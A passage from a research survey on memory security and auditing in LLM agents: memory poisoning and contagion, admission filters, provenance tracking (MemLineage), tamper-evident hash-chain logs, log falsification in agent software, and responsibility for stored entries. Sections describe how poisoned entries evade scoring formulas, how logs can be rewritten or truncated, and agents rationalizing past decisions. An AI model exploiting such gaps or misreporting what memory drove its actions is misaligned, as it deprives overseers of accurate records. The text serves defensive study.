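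*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) counted phrases that signal authority, such as "studies show", before and after a model summarized stored answers. Their frequency rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words, apparently because the model kept these phrases along with the main claims next to them and cut much of the surrounding text.

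People also lose track of where their memories came from. Psychologists call it a source monitoring failure when someone confuses what they were told with what they saw. In the sleeper effect, a claim from a doubtful source keeps influencing people after they forget who made it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares these mistakes to those of agents that keep a memory but no record of its origin.

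Consolidation can preserve links to the original sources. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a memory system that summarizes how something changed over time, such as the price of a backpack, and links each summary to the facts, conversations and images behind it. It scored 8.20% to 9.98% above the best competing system on average. The system also used a new search method, so the improvement can't be credited to provenance alone, but keeping the sources evidently didn't stop the memory from being useful.

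### Spread through shared stores

In a shared store, one agent's unsourced rule can become another agent's starting point. Liu tested a mild version of this, using a bias instead of a planted falsehood. A first agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which one to save. A second agent then retrieved the saved answers to help it answer new questions. Liu measured the distance between its answers and those it gave when a neutral evaluator had chosen what to save. The distance is zero if the two sets of answers score alike.

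The distance was 13.18 when the store kept the answers intact and 2.03 when a model summarized them, a reduction of 84%. Shortening the text naturally weakens a bias towards long text. In a separate series, the distance rose from 1.2 when a fifth of the entries were biased to 9.7 when all of them were.

This is weak evidence for contagion in general. The effect appeared on one older DeepSeek model but not on DeepSeek V4-Pro or, in a single run, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu also tested a bias towards authoritative phrasing. The distance of 11.45 reported for it in the abstract comes from one exploratory run, and all 15 controlled runs gave zero. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because Liu defines the evaluator's scores as lying between 0 and 1, and a distance of 13.18 is impossible on that scale. "No observed safe threshold" means only that the bias spread at 20%, the lowest share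 Liu tried.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites the experiment as showing that bias passes to future agents with no safe threshold, but leaves out the models that were immune. It may be citing an earlier draft. Even so, anyone who reads only the survey gets a stronger claim than the experiment supports, which is roughly what happened with the supplier's email.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) offers better evidence that planted beliefs persist and spread. Of 1,473 simulated agents that had adopted a planted belief, almost none lost it over periods of up to 15 time steps. The belief reappeared in 69% of what these agents later wrote. An instruction to spread it appeared in 68% of their output counting paraphrases, but in only 55% word for word. A company that searches its memory stores for the original wording would therefore miss the paraphrased copies.

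*Always-On Agents* concludes that when someone retracts a contribution, the retraction must reach every derived copy in every agent that read it. The same problem can occur within a single agent. Lin and colleagues describe work by Shang and colleagues on an agent that repeatedly distilled new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

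An easy precaution is to tell the reading agent that the text came from another agent. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* reported a test at the software company Arcade.dev in which such a warning reduced one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The foundation calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". The figures come from *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a conference abstract by Arcade's Argha, which acknowledges that some classes of attack remain unmitigated. It does not give the models, the sample size or a definition of contamination, so the 33.3% is not a reliable figure to plan around. The test may have been tiny, since 8 of 9 and 3 of 9 give these percentages when truncated to one decimal place, although larger samples would also fit.

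### Separating sources and approving writes

A company can keep outside material out of the store that its agents treat as policy. The invoice agent could save suppliers' statements in one store and read the company's rules from another that only finance can change. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a stricter arrangement at the company Terzo, where agents do not share a database and each publishes only a stable description of its decisions and current state. The drawback is that what one agent learns reaches the others only if someone transfers it.

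Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, want experts to control which memories become authoritative. They run agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. After an experiment, an agent may propose new memories based on corrections, failures and results. Each proposal keeps a record of where it came from and becomes authoritative only after evaluation, expert review, versioning and approval. They add that a remembered approval must never replace the authorization record itself. An invoice agent that recalls "compliance cleared this supplier" should therefore look up the clearance. This advice comes from practice rather than an experiment, and seems better suited to a facility with a limited number of procedures than to an agent that writes hundreds of case notes a day.

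*When Agents Remember Too Much* automates the review. In its defence, AM-Sentry, a model scores each candidate entry before the store accepts it. The middle of three levels of strictness combines the scores like this:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad\qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

Here $u$ is the entry's likely usefulness and $r$ its reliability. The score $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a plain fact. The origin score $o$ is 1 for the user, 0.8 for internal email, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted outsider. The store accepts the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

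An outsider's instruction gets $V = 0.8$ and fails. But if the same outsider writes that a supplier's accounts department has a new email address, $V$ is only 0.08, because that counts as contact information. If the model rates the address as essential ($u = 1$), $U$ is at least 0.6 even with a reliability of zero, and the store accepts it. Even a direct order can be accepted if it comes from a client, because $V$ is then 0.5. These gaps may help explain why GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash still admitted at least 70% of the poisoned entries at this level.

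At the strictest level, one model explicitly judges whether an entry could change the agent's behavior, and a second model checks the first for signs of manipulation. This cut admissions to an average of 15% for three models, though Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. AM-Sentry can also screen entries at retrieval. With both the strictest level and this screen in use, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behavior, or 20% with Llama.

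To measure how the restrictions affected ordinary work, the researchers gave the agents a simulated workweek of 32 emails and calendar events, followed by questions and tasks. With the memory system A-Mem, answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash hardly changed. For most other models, the strictest level or the screen lowered the F1 score by 0.01 to 0.04, on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with a reference answer. Llama's score fell further because it blocked legitimate entries indiscriminately. Results with ExpeL, a memory system that stores past attempts at tasks, also got worse as the policy grew stricter.

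That is a small drawback for most of these models, but the attackers in the test did not know about the defence, and an attacker who did could write entries that exploit gaps in the formula. The retrieval screen also drops entries that contradict trusted information. This would block a forged limit, but it could also block a true correction if the outdated entry has a more trusted source. The simulated week included moved meetings and deadlines, so the problem was evidently small over five days. It could grow over several years as more trusted entries go out of date.

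### Weighting retrieval by trust

A store can also accept doubtful entries and rank them lower when an agent searches. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tried this with a hospital-records agent. Each candidate entry received a trust score based on the safety of its program code, its relevance and whether its answer matched the known correct one. Scores fell as entries aged, and the search favored entries with high scores.

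The outcome depended on the model, and both models tested are old. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones, which left the agent with an empty memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every stored entry had the top trust score of 1.0, so weighting the search by trust could not separate the poisoned entries from the harmless ones.

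These scores were based only on an entry's content, not on who had submitted it. Recording a user's name on each entry might not have kept the first forgery out, because the attacker in this test is an ordinary user. But it would have let someone who later discovered one poisoned entry look up everything else from the same person. *SMSR* (2026) also criticizes trust scores of this kind for being heuristic, with no guaranteed limit on successful attacks.

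*MemPoison* reports more encouraging results for a defence that sanitizes memory. With the defence, poisoned entries shifted 27% of responses on average, at most half the rate for undefended agents. Accuracy on clean tasks was 93%, within the range for undefended agents. The share of responses shifted ranged from 8% at the lowest level of difficulty to 37% at the highest.

### MemLineage: refusing actions that descend from untrusted text

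*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps outside material in the store but restricts what an agent may do based on it. Each entry includes its writer's cryptographic signature, the time, a fingerprint of the source data, a trust level and a list of parents. An entry's parents are the entries that were in the model's context when it wrote that entry. The parent links join the entries into a derivation graph.

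Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A new entry takes the level of its least trusted parent, as long as that parent influenced it enough:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c) > \tau\,]\cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, estimates how much parent $p$ influenced entry $c$. The term in bold equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the supplier's email has level 3. The case note has the email's claim as its parent, so it also gets level 3. So do the summary and the April rule, since rewording the claim doesn't remove the label.

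Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks which memory entries each detail came from. The company's rules define which sources may authorize what. For example, a genuine bill can determine who gets a transfer, but an outsider's note can't. The gate can allow the action, refuse it, ask a person, or have the agent try again without the untrusted entries. It can also replace just the suspect detail with a value from a trusted source. The agent can still use the supplier's email to answer a question.

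A signature identifies who wrote an entry but not what the entry came from. In one test, an agent summarizes a vendor's document under the user's name, and in the next session it retrieves only the summary. The summary's signature is valid, so a system that checks only signatures lets the agent send the email that the document was written to trigger. MemLineage finds the vendor's document among the summary's sources and blocks the email.

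Ouyang and Hou compared several approaches in a scripted test, which had no live model:

| Approach | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks kept | Actions kept when trusted and outside sources mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check signatures only | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | not tested |
| Withhold all memory | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | not tested |
| Refuse sensitive actions if any outside text is in context | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
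| MemLineage | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |

The last column matters most for an invoice agent, whose work always mixes company records with suppliers' documents. A scripted test can show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would help. In small tests with live models and no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither did. On six banking tasks from a public benchmark, MemLineage's repair option stopped every attack and the agent completed five tasks, compared with two without a defence. But the benchmark's answer key supplied the trusted payment details, whereas a company would have to label its own sources.

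The defence fails if a link is missing. When the agent saved an entry without naming its untrusted parent, the entry counted as trusted and the harmful action went ahead. A strict setting refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without parents. This stopped the harmful action but also blocked one of the four ordinary tasks, in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email.

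Labels can also fade. A second model may estimate the weights, at the cost of an extra model call for each write, and Ouyang and Hou simulated one that grows less certain with every step. It gives the first link 0.9 and each later link 30% less, so the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the external label survives four steps and disappears at the fifth, after which the entry counts as trusted. If a store consolidated its entries every month, a forged rule could lose its label in under half a year. (That is an extrapolation, since the test had no calendar.)

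A company can avoid fading by giving every parent a weight of 1, as the scripted comparison of attacks did. The external label then spreads to every entry written while outside text is in the agent's context. An invoice agent has a supplier's document in its context for nearly every task, so most of its case notes would soon carry the label, including those that didn't draw on the document. Ouyang and Hou tested only a few short workflows, which can't show how quickly this would happen in a real store. That speed may well determine whether the method is practical.

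### When a good source is wrong or a bad source is right

Suppose a buyer in purchasing gets a forged email announcing that a supplier has changed banks, believes it, and tells the agent to save the new account number. The entry has a trusted author and a valid signature. If the buyer forwards the email, the agent can store it as the entry's parent, and a gate like MemLineage's can block payments that rely on it. If the buyer types in the number, the entry has no parent and is treated as trusted. Under the strict setting, the agent would ask for confirmation, which the buyer would probably give in good faith. Provenance shows who entered the number, when, and which later entries relied on it, so the company knows whom to ask, but it doesn't show whether the number is right.

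Suppose the email is genuine. Its label is the same, because provenance describes the route a statement took, not whether it is true. The gate blocks payment into the new account, and an honest supplier waits for its money. MemLineage probably lost its four mixed-source actions this way, since its repair option needs a trusted value to fall back on. The company needs a second source, so somebody in purchasing can call the number already on file and save the result as a new entry, with the call as its source. Provenance shows that the call is necessary, because the email is still a single source no matter how many notes repeat it. If the supplier had only written that its office closes in August, the agent could use the statement without a call.

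An approved entry can also become false, as the EUR 250 limit did when finance lowered it. The old entry came from an official document, had a named approver and drew on nothing from an outsider. Every defence described here accepts it, and a search weighted by source would rank it above a note from a plant clerk who has heard about the change. Provenance shows that the entry was legitimate when the agent saved it, and a derivation graph can list the other entries that repeat the old limit.

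To detect the change itself, the company has to compare the entry with its source again. Argha's design makes this easier by saving a fingerprint of the source file with the entry, so a later check can detect whether the file has changed. This works only if finance edits the same file. If finance publishes the new limit as a separate document, neither the fingerprint nor a citation to the old policy version will show the change.

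## Reconstructing what an agent remembered when it decided

Provenance can show that the EUR 250 limit came from a genuine procedure, but not whether the limit was in the model's context on 10 March, when the agent accepted a price difference of EUR 180, or whether the agent would have paid without it.

A **memory audit** reconstructs the part that stored information played in a past decision. For this payment, it has to answer five questions:

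- What did the store hold on 10 March?
- Which entries did the agent retrieve?
- What text did the model receive?
- What did the agent do?
- Who could have changed the store, the search settings, the text or the logs, then or later?

*Always-On Agents* counted 88 works that deal with auditing in roughly this sense and found most of them shallow. If nobody recorded which memory entries led to which actions when the agent acted, an auditor can read what the store holds today but has to guess at the links.

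### Auditing the store and auditing a decision

An audit of the memory store can show which facts an agent had stored, but not whether those facts reached the model when it made a decision. In the tests in *Keep It InMind* (2026), most memory systems could state a fact almost perfectly when asked for it directly, even after 38 sessions on other matters. When a request depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model's context in at most 12% of runs. One system correctly reported a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, then recommended macarons, which contain almonds. An auditor who tested that system only by asking about allergies would have missed the failure.

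In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a memory store preserves. They simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, such as a liking for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affects the user's decisions. An agent helped each user with tasks that could bring out these characteristics but didn't name them. Another model then tried to reconstruct the characteristics from the agent's memory alone, reading either the whole store or the five entries that the system's own search returned for each characteristic. A score of 1 means full recovery.

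| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery from the whole store | Recovery from five retrieved entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | not applicable |
| Full text of conversations | 99.9% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem | 99.9% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 99.9% | 0.130 | 0.465 |

The agent without memory completed as many tasks as the others, so completing tasks is not evidence of good memory. This is largely because the users asked for ordinary help that a model could give without knowing them. An invoice agent that didn't know the limit would fail far more often. Mem-T scored low in the third column because its store had become too large for the reading model's context, a problem auditors may also run into.

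One-off events were the hardest to recover. A-Mem's search scored 0.351 on them, compared with 0.721 on preferences about how to receive help. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping an event linked to its circumstances and consequences. Approvals and exceptions are one-off events, so an auditor might find a rule in the store but not the occasion when a specialist made an exception to it.

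An audit of the decision also needs the text the model received. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found that the agent's logs can list which memory files the software put into the model's context and the number of characters from each. Investigators can build an approximate timeline by combining that list with the versions of the files that the agent itself read or wrote. This method misses any change a person made by editing a file directly.

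Saving each request as it goes to the model is more reliable. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a recorder that does this and also captures entries that the agent's software inserts into a request without saving them in its own history. With the request of 10 March on file, an auditor could read whether it contained EUR 250.

### How a log reveals tampering

These files are of little use if somebody can rewrite them without being noticed. An *append-only* log accepts new lines but no changes to old ones. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system that keeps all its state in such files, so an investigator can rebuild the state by replaying the lines in order and trace any fact to the step that created it. An administrator with disk access may still be able to edit an append-only file, but a *tamper-evident* log makes it possible to detect the edit.

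The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each line $e_i$ gets a fingerprint $h_i$ that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

A toy version of $H$ starts with a fingerprint of zero. For each new line, it triples the previous fingerprint, adds the line's amount and keeps the last three digits.

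| Line in the log | Amount | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if the first amount becomes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March: agent retrieves limit | 250 | 250 | 100 |
| 10 March: agent pays, difference | 180 | 930 | 480 |
| 20 March: store receives new limit | 100 | 890 | 540 |

Suppose the employee who was late in updating the store changes the first amount to 100, so that the agent appears to have seen the new limit and ignored it. The first fingerprint no longer matches its line. If the employee recalculates it, the second stops matching, and so on down the log. Once the employee has recalculated all three, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 540. Anyone who noted 890 on 20 March can tell that something changed. (The toy function gives 1,250 the same fingerprint as 250. With a real hash function, finding two such texts is practically impossible.)

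So the method depends on someone outside the employee's control holding the last fingerprint. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, acknowledges that its own log has this limit. Whoever controls both the log and the program that verifies it can rewrite the chain from any point. They can also remove lines from the end and leave a valid chain. The first two lines above, for example, form a valid chain ending in 930, so the outside party should also keep the number of lines. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Its own design has several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint.

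Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank the protection of logs on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. In their test, checking each action beforehand and logging it in tamper-evident form added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to omit these steps. They also point out that a well-protected log can lack the one field an auditor needs. If the log doesn't record which version of the limit the agent applied, nobody can determine from it whether the payment complied.

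### What an intact log does not prove

The chain in the table would verify equally well if the first line had been false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with aider, a coding agent. They gave aider's log a hash chain and made the software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the log omitted the model's reply, and in the other 14 it included a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. A second log, kept by a separate process between the software and the model, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

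Logs can also have gaps even when no one is dishonest. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent left some of the model's tool calls out of its logs. SWE-agent accepts one call per turn, and when the model sent several, it rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

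Careful reading doesn't make up for this. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 logs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered versions as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. Comparison with the second log worked much better. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. No run lasted more than seven minutes, so these results don't show whether the method would work over months.

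*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a log written only by the audited party can't establish that it is complete. In an invented case, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three outgoing emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. The researchers call that email "undecidable", and the auditor should name the missing information that would settle it.

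Disproving a claim therefore also takes much less evidence than supporting it. The payment of 10 March alone disproves "Every March payment was within the limit then in force." To support such a claim, an auditor needs a complete list of payments from a source other than the agent and its operators. Bank statements provide this, but they don't record what the agent remembered. The model provider could be the second source for that. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside log byte for byte.

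Even a complete log of what the model received can contain false information. In another test, the software changed a failed result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of model traffic recorded a pass. Only a separate log of the programs that had run revealed the change. Similarly, if the company had logged everything on 10 March, the log would still have contained a limit that had ended nine days earlier.

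### LEDGER: rules instead of a model's judgement

Logs help after a dispute has begun, whereas *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make the store itself easier to audit. A language model proposes facts, but fixed rules determine the current value, settle conflicts between sources and control how much a deletion removes. Statements by users, results from tools and changes to program code have the highest trust, documents come next, and the agent's own statements come last. A new value from an equally or more trusted source closes the old entry and opens another. A conflicting value from a less trusted source goes into a separate file for auditors, and the model never sees it. When a user asks to have a fact forgotten, the system erases all values of that fact and keeps only a marker of the deletion.

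The researchers generated histories of software projects in which facts changed, and asked 512 questions about them. They compared LEDGER with Mem0 and with full replay, which gives the model the entire history every time. GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions for every system.

| Result | LEDGER | Full replay | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about an earlier date | 69 of 93 | 74 of 93 | 27 of 93 |
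| Questions where a deleted value reached the model | 0 | 46 | 18 |
| Questions where a deleted value reached the user | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Correct answers overall | 90.9% | 82.1% | 66.8% |

Mem0 did badly on questions about earlier dates because it overwrites old values. Replay did slightly better than LEDGER on these questions because it never loses anything, while LEDGER has no answer for dates before the first statement of a fact that it extracted. LEDGER answered 62 of 67 questions correctly when a less trusted source had contradicted the user, compared with 31 for replay. The deletion figures depend on the set-up, because the requests only described the fact to forget and the researchers had connected Mem0 in a way that deletes only by identification number.

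Replay's results also show why an auditor shouldn't infer what a model saw from a correct answer. Its answers were right 82.1% of the time, but the text it supplied to the model passed the researchers' check for only 21.9% of the questions. Part of that gap arises because replay can't signal that it has nothing relevant. The model often picked out the current value from text that also contained several old ones, but it got worse at this as the history grew. Over a simulated 540 days, replay's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 70.5%, while LEDGER's stayed between 85.0% and 93.3%.

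Islam and colleagues built both the system and the test, and both assume the same ranking of sources. On new histories from the same generator, LEDGER's lead over replay shrank from 8.8 points to 4.9. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of memory for personal conversations, LEDGER alone scored 41.0% and replay scored 74.8%, although a version of LEDGER that also searches the original conversations matched replay. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the main gap is that "no agent performs a downstream task". The results therefore show whether the right facts reached a model, but not whether an agent would pay the right invoices.

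LEDGER would also have misled an auditor about 10 March, because it dates each change from when the store receives it and so would show the EUR 250 limit ending on 20 March. Its ranking also suits finance poorly, because a new official procedure could not override an older remark by a clerk. Both the dating and the ranking would have to change before a company could rely on LEDGER for this kind of question.

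### The same entries with different status markers

When a limit changes, a store like LEDGER keeps the old entry's text and changes a marker that gives its status. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, tested what happens if only the markers are wrong. They kept the stored text, the question and the model fixed, and made the markers missing, outdated, reversed or contradictory. In one example, a user asks for this week's to-do items. The store holds two, but one has lost its marker, so the software passes only the other to the model.

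The faults changed what the model would see in 96.25% of 2,080 cases. That figure is little evidence of how common such faults are, because the researchers chose changes that the source material supported. In a selected set of 298 comparisons across six models, the faults cut the share of correct answers to LongMemEval questions from 70.9% to 30.4%. On a second benchmark, Memora, which also penalizes the use of forgotten information, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.37. Restoring the right markers reversed most of the decline, but the researchers took them from the benchmarks' answer data, which no company has.

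An auditor who reads only the text of the entries would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. For example, if someone reversed the markers on the two invoice limits, the store would still contain both amounts with their sources intact. Liu and colleagues recommend logging each decision to admit or exclude an entry, alongside the text that reached the model. Their experiment did not save the admission decisions separately, so it can't show which of the two steps caused a wrong answer.

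### What a decision record must contain

An auditor who has all these logs may still have to piece together why the agent accepted the invoice. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asks what a single record made at the time would need to contain. Such a record is sufficient if it is true and if, together with its cited items, it gives a reader enough to explain the decision, see how far others may rely on it, work it out again, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. For the payment of 10 March, the answers could look like this:

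| Question | Answer for the payment |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The supplier claims EUR 180 more than the order |
| Why was the matter still open? | The prices differ, and the answer depends on a limit that can change |
| What material did the decision use? | Invoice, purchase order, supplier's preferred status, the entry "limit is EUR 250" |
| Who or what decided? | The invoice agent, with its model version, acting for finance |
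| Which rule applied, and how? | Accept differences below EUR 250 from preferred suppliers; 180 is below 250 |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Payment of this invoice only |
| What does the result not establish? | That the higher price is correct, or that the supplier may charge it again |
| What must hold for the result to stand? | The EUR 250 limit is in force on 10 March, and the supplier is preferred |
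| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, from the listed material, though the model's wording may vary |
| How can someone challenge it? | Tell accounts payable that the limit or the supplier's status was wrong |

An auditor can find the mistake by checking the condition about the limit against finance's current procedure. The condition fails because that limit ended on 1 March. The record accurately describes a wrong decision, and Brandes regards making such errors findable as the record's purpose. The answer about what the payment does *not* establish could also keep a later agent from treating the payment as a precedent.

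Brandes would reserve this format for open matters and use an ordinary log where a fixed rule clearly decides. Most invoices match their orders, so an ordinary log would be enough for them. This one arguably needs the format, because Brandes counts a matter as open if, among other reasons, the answer depends on a condition that may change.

The agent also has to write the record at the time it pays, because a reader can't tell an honest record written later from a rationalization. Brandes takes this requirement from United States administrative law, in which courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted and distrust any it adds later.

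Software can check only part of this. Brandes's record format accepted a version in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Further checks caught the empty fields, but a record that falsely reported a split vote as unanimous passed them all. Empty answers also appear on real forms. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained restrictions under European law, and 18 gave no reason why the item broke the rule. One had the French word for "empty" in a required field. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. Nobody has tested whether auditors find more errors with these decision records. An agent that has to produce hundreds a day could easily fall back on stock phrases.

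### Asking the agent which memory it used

A company could also ask the agent why it paid, but the model would generate a new answer from whatever is in its context then. If the auditor asks on 25 March, the store holds the EUR 100 limit, and the agent could give a plausible explanation based on an entry it had not seen on 10 March.

An explanation from the time of the payment is better, but it is still only the agent's word. An outside log can prove that the agent made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Dai and colleagues asked three models to examine agents' logs and quote the evidence for their conclusions. Only 41% to 69% of the quoted passages came from something other than the agent's own statements, and the models overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. So an auditor who gives the log to another model may get back the agent's own account, stated more confidently.

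The agent's behaviour doesn't conclusively show whether it used a memory entry either. Xu and colleagues analysed 8,000 runs of a coding agent with three memory systems. A judging model compared each entry that reached the agent's model with what the agent could already see, then followed the agent's later actions. Most entries were irrelevant to the task, and between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones went unused, depending on the system. In two systems, most deliveries only repeated information still in the context. If the invoice agent had both the old procedure and the memory entry open, either could explain why it paid the EUR 180, and correcting only the entry might not have changed the payment.

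Self-reports can still tell people where to look. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 12 developers interviewed had trouble confirming which of their written rules an agent had followed. The paper then introduces a tool in which the agent reports the memory entries it uses and the developer can inspect and correct them. In a study with 132 participants, those who had the tool performed better than those with automatic memory or plain instruction files. Because the tool combined several features, this result supports supervised memory in general but doesn't show that the agent's reports were accurate.

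The most direct way to test whether an agent relied on an entry is to change the entry and see whether the decision changes. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) applies this idea to retrieval by varying which memories an agent receives to estimate what each contributes. For the payment of 10 March, an auditor could take the saved request, replace 250 with 100 and run both versions in a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. If the agent pays in one run and calls a specialist in the other, the decision depended on the entry.

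One run of each version would not be enough. When Liu and colleagues gave models the same LongMemEval input a second time, 9 of 30 answers switched between right and wrong. The auditor also needs the model that made the original decision, which the provider may have withdrawn.

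## Who answers for what an agent remembers

Suppose the auditor reruns the decision of 10 March and finds that the payment depended on the entry "limit is EUR 250". The company now knows what went wrong, but it may still not know who should have changed the entry, who owes the auditor an explanation, or who bears the loss. These can be three different people.

### Five roles that can come apart

For any memory entry, a company may need to know:

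- who **caused** it, by supplying a fact, saving a note or running the software that produced it;
- who **owns** it, and so must approve, review and correct it;
- who **can correct** it, which takes write access and enough knowledge to tell what is right;
- who must **explain** it to an auditor, a customer or a court;
- who is **liable** for the harm it does.

A consolidation run combined a genuine rule and a supplier's forgery into the derived entry "accept deviations below EUR 250", so the supplier and the software both helped cause it. An administrator can change the entry but doesn't know the purchasing rules, and the finance staff who know them are unaware that it exists. The head of accounts payable has to explain the resulting payment, and the company bears the loss. Because the entry has no owner, no one was due to review it.

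An entry is *unaccountable* if any of the five roles has no holder, or has one nobody can identify. An entry with perfect provenance can still be unaccountable, because someone can know who wrote it without knowing who must correct it now.

Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organizations for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) and concluded that no role owns agent memory. One architect described a coding agent whose memory had become "infiltrated". The agent responded strangely until somebody cleared its memory and reloaded the code, which suggests that the team couldn't identify the bad entry. The finding is preliminary because only three of the 16 discussed agent memory in depth, and more than half of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems.

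*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's memory entries may come from the agent itself, a user, another agent or the organization, so the software needs rules for who may create, approve, edit, share or delete each one. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists ownership and correction among its open questions.

### The responsibility-gap argument

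Some philosophers doubt that anybody can be responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a Mars vehicle that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When similar ground comes into view, the vehicle uses the estimate to choose a route. One day it falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to drive there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on facts it gathered after landing.

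This vehicle is, in effect, an agent with memory. Applied to a memory entry, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could control or foresee it.
2. Nobody could control or foresee what the entry would lead the agent to do.
3. So nobody is responsible for what it did.

The first premise is plausible for blame, since a clerk who correctly reported the limit in January doesn't deserve blame for a payment in March. It is much less plausible for the other kinds of responsibility, but this difference is easy to miss because Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. *Role responsibility* comes with a position. The head of accounts payable must explain a wrong payment and have it corrected because payments are that office's job, even if nobody there could have foreseen the mistake.

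Role responsibility fails, though, when a company names someone as the owner of 2,000 entries but gives them no write access and no time to read them. The owner can then be blamed for entries they couldn't check or correct, which is the injustice Matthias worried about.

The second premise combines two kinds of foresight that should be kept separate. Anyone who lets an agent save rules can predict that some of them will go out of date, and can arrange for somebody to check them, even though nobody could have predicted that this entry would cost EUR 180 on 10 March. Being able to predict and check for outdated rules is the basis for a duty to review. A company that could have checked the entry had control over it, even if it never did so.

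This reply works better for memory stores than for the machines that worried Matthias most. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct facts stored as explicit symbols, but sees a deeper problem in neural networks, whose contents people can only infer from behavior. An agent combines a readable memory store with a neural network. Finance could have read the entry and changed 250 to 100, but nobody can be certain how the model will apply either figure. If an agent misapplies a correct entry and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the second premise may well hold.

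The conclusion also requires more than showing that no one person had full control, since several people may each have had some. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. For example, a clerk, a vendor and an approver may each contribute a little to a bad outcome, though each contribution would have been harmless alone. Engineers in the car industry described a version of this to Gopinath and colleagues. Teams owned particular data sources, models or checks, but no one's role included responsibility for the chain connecting them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that responsibility gets harder to assign as systems become more complex.

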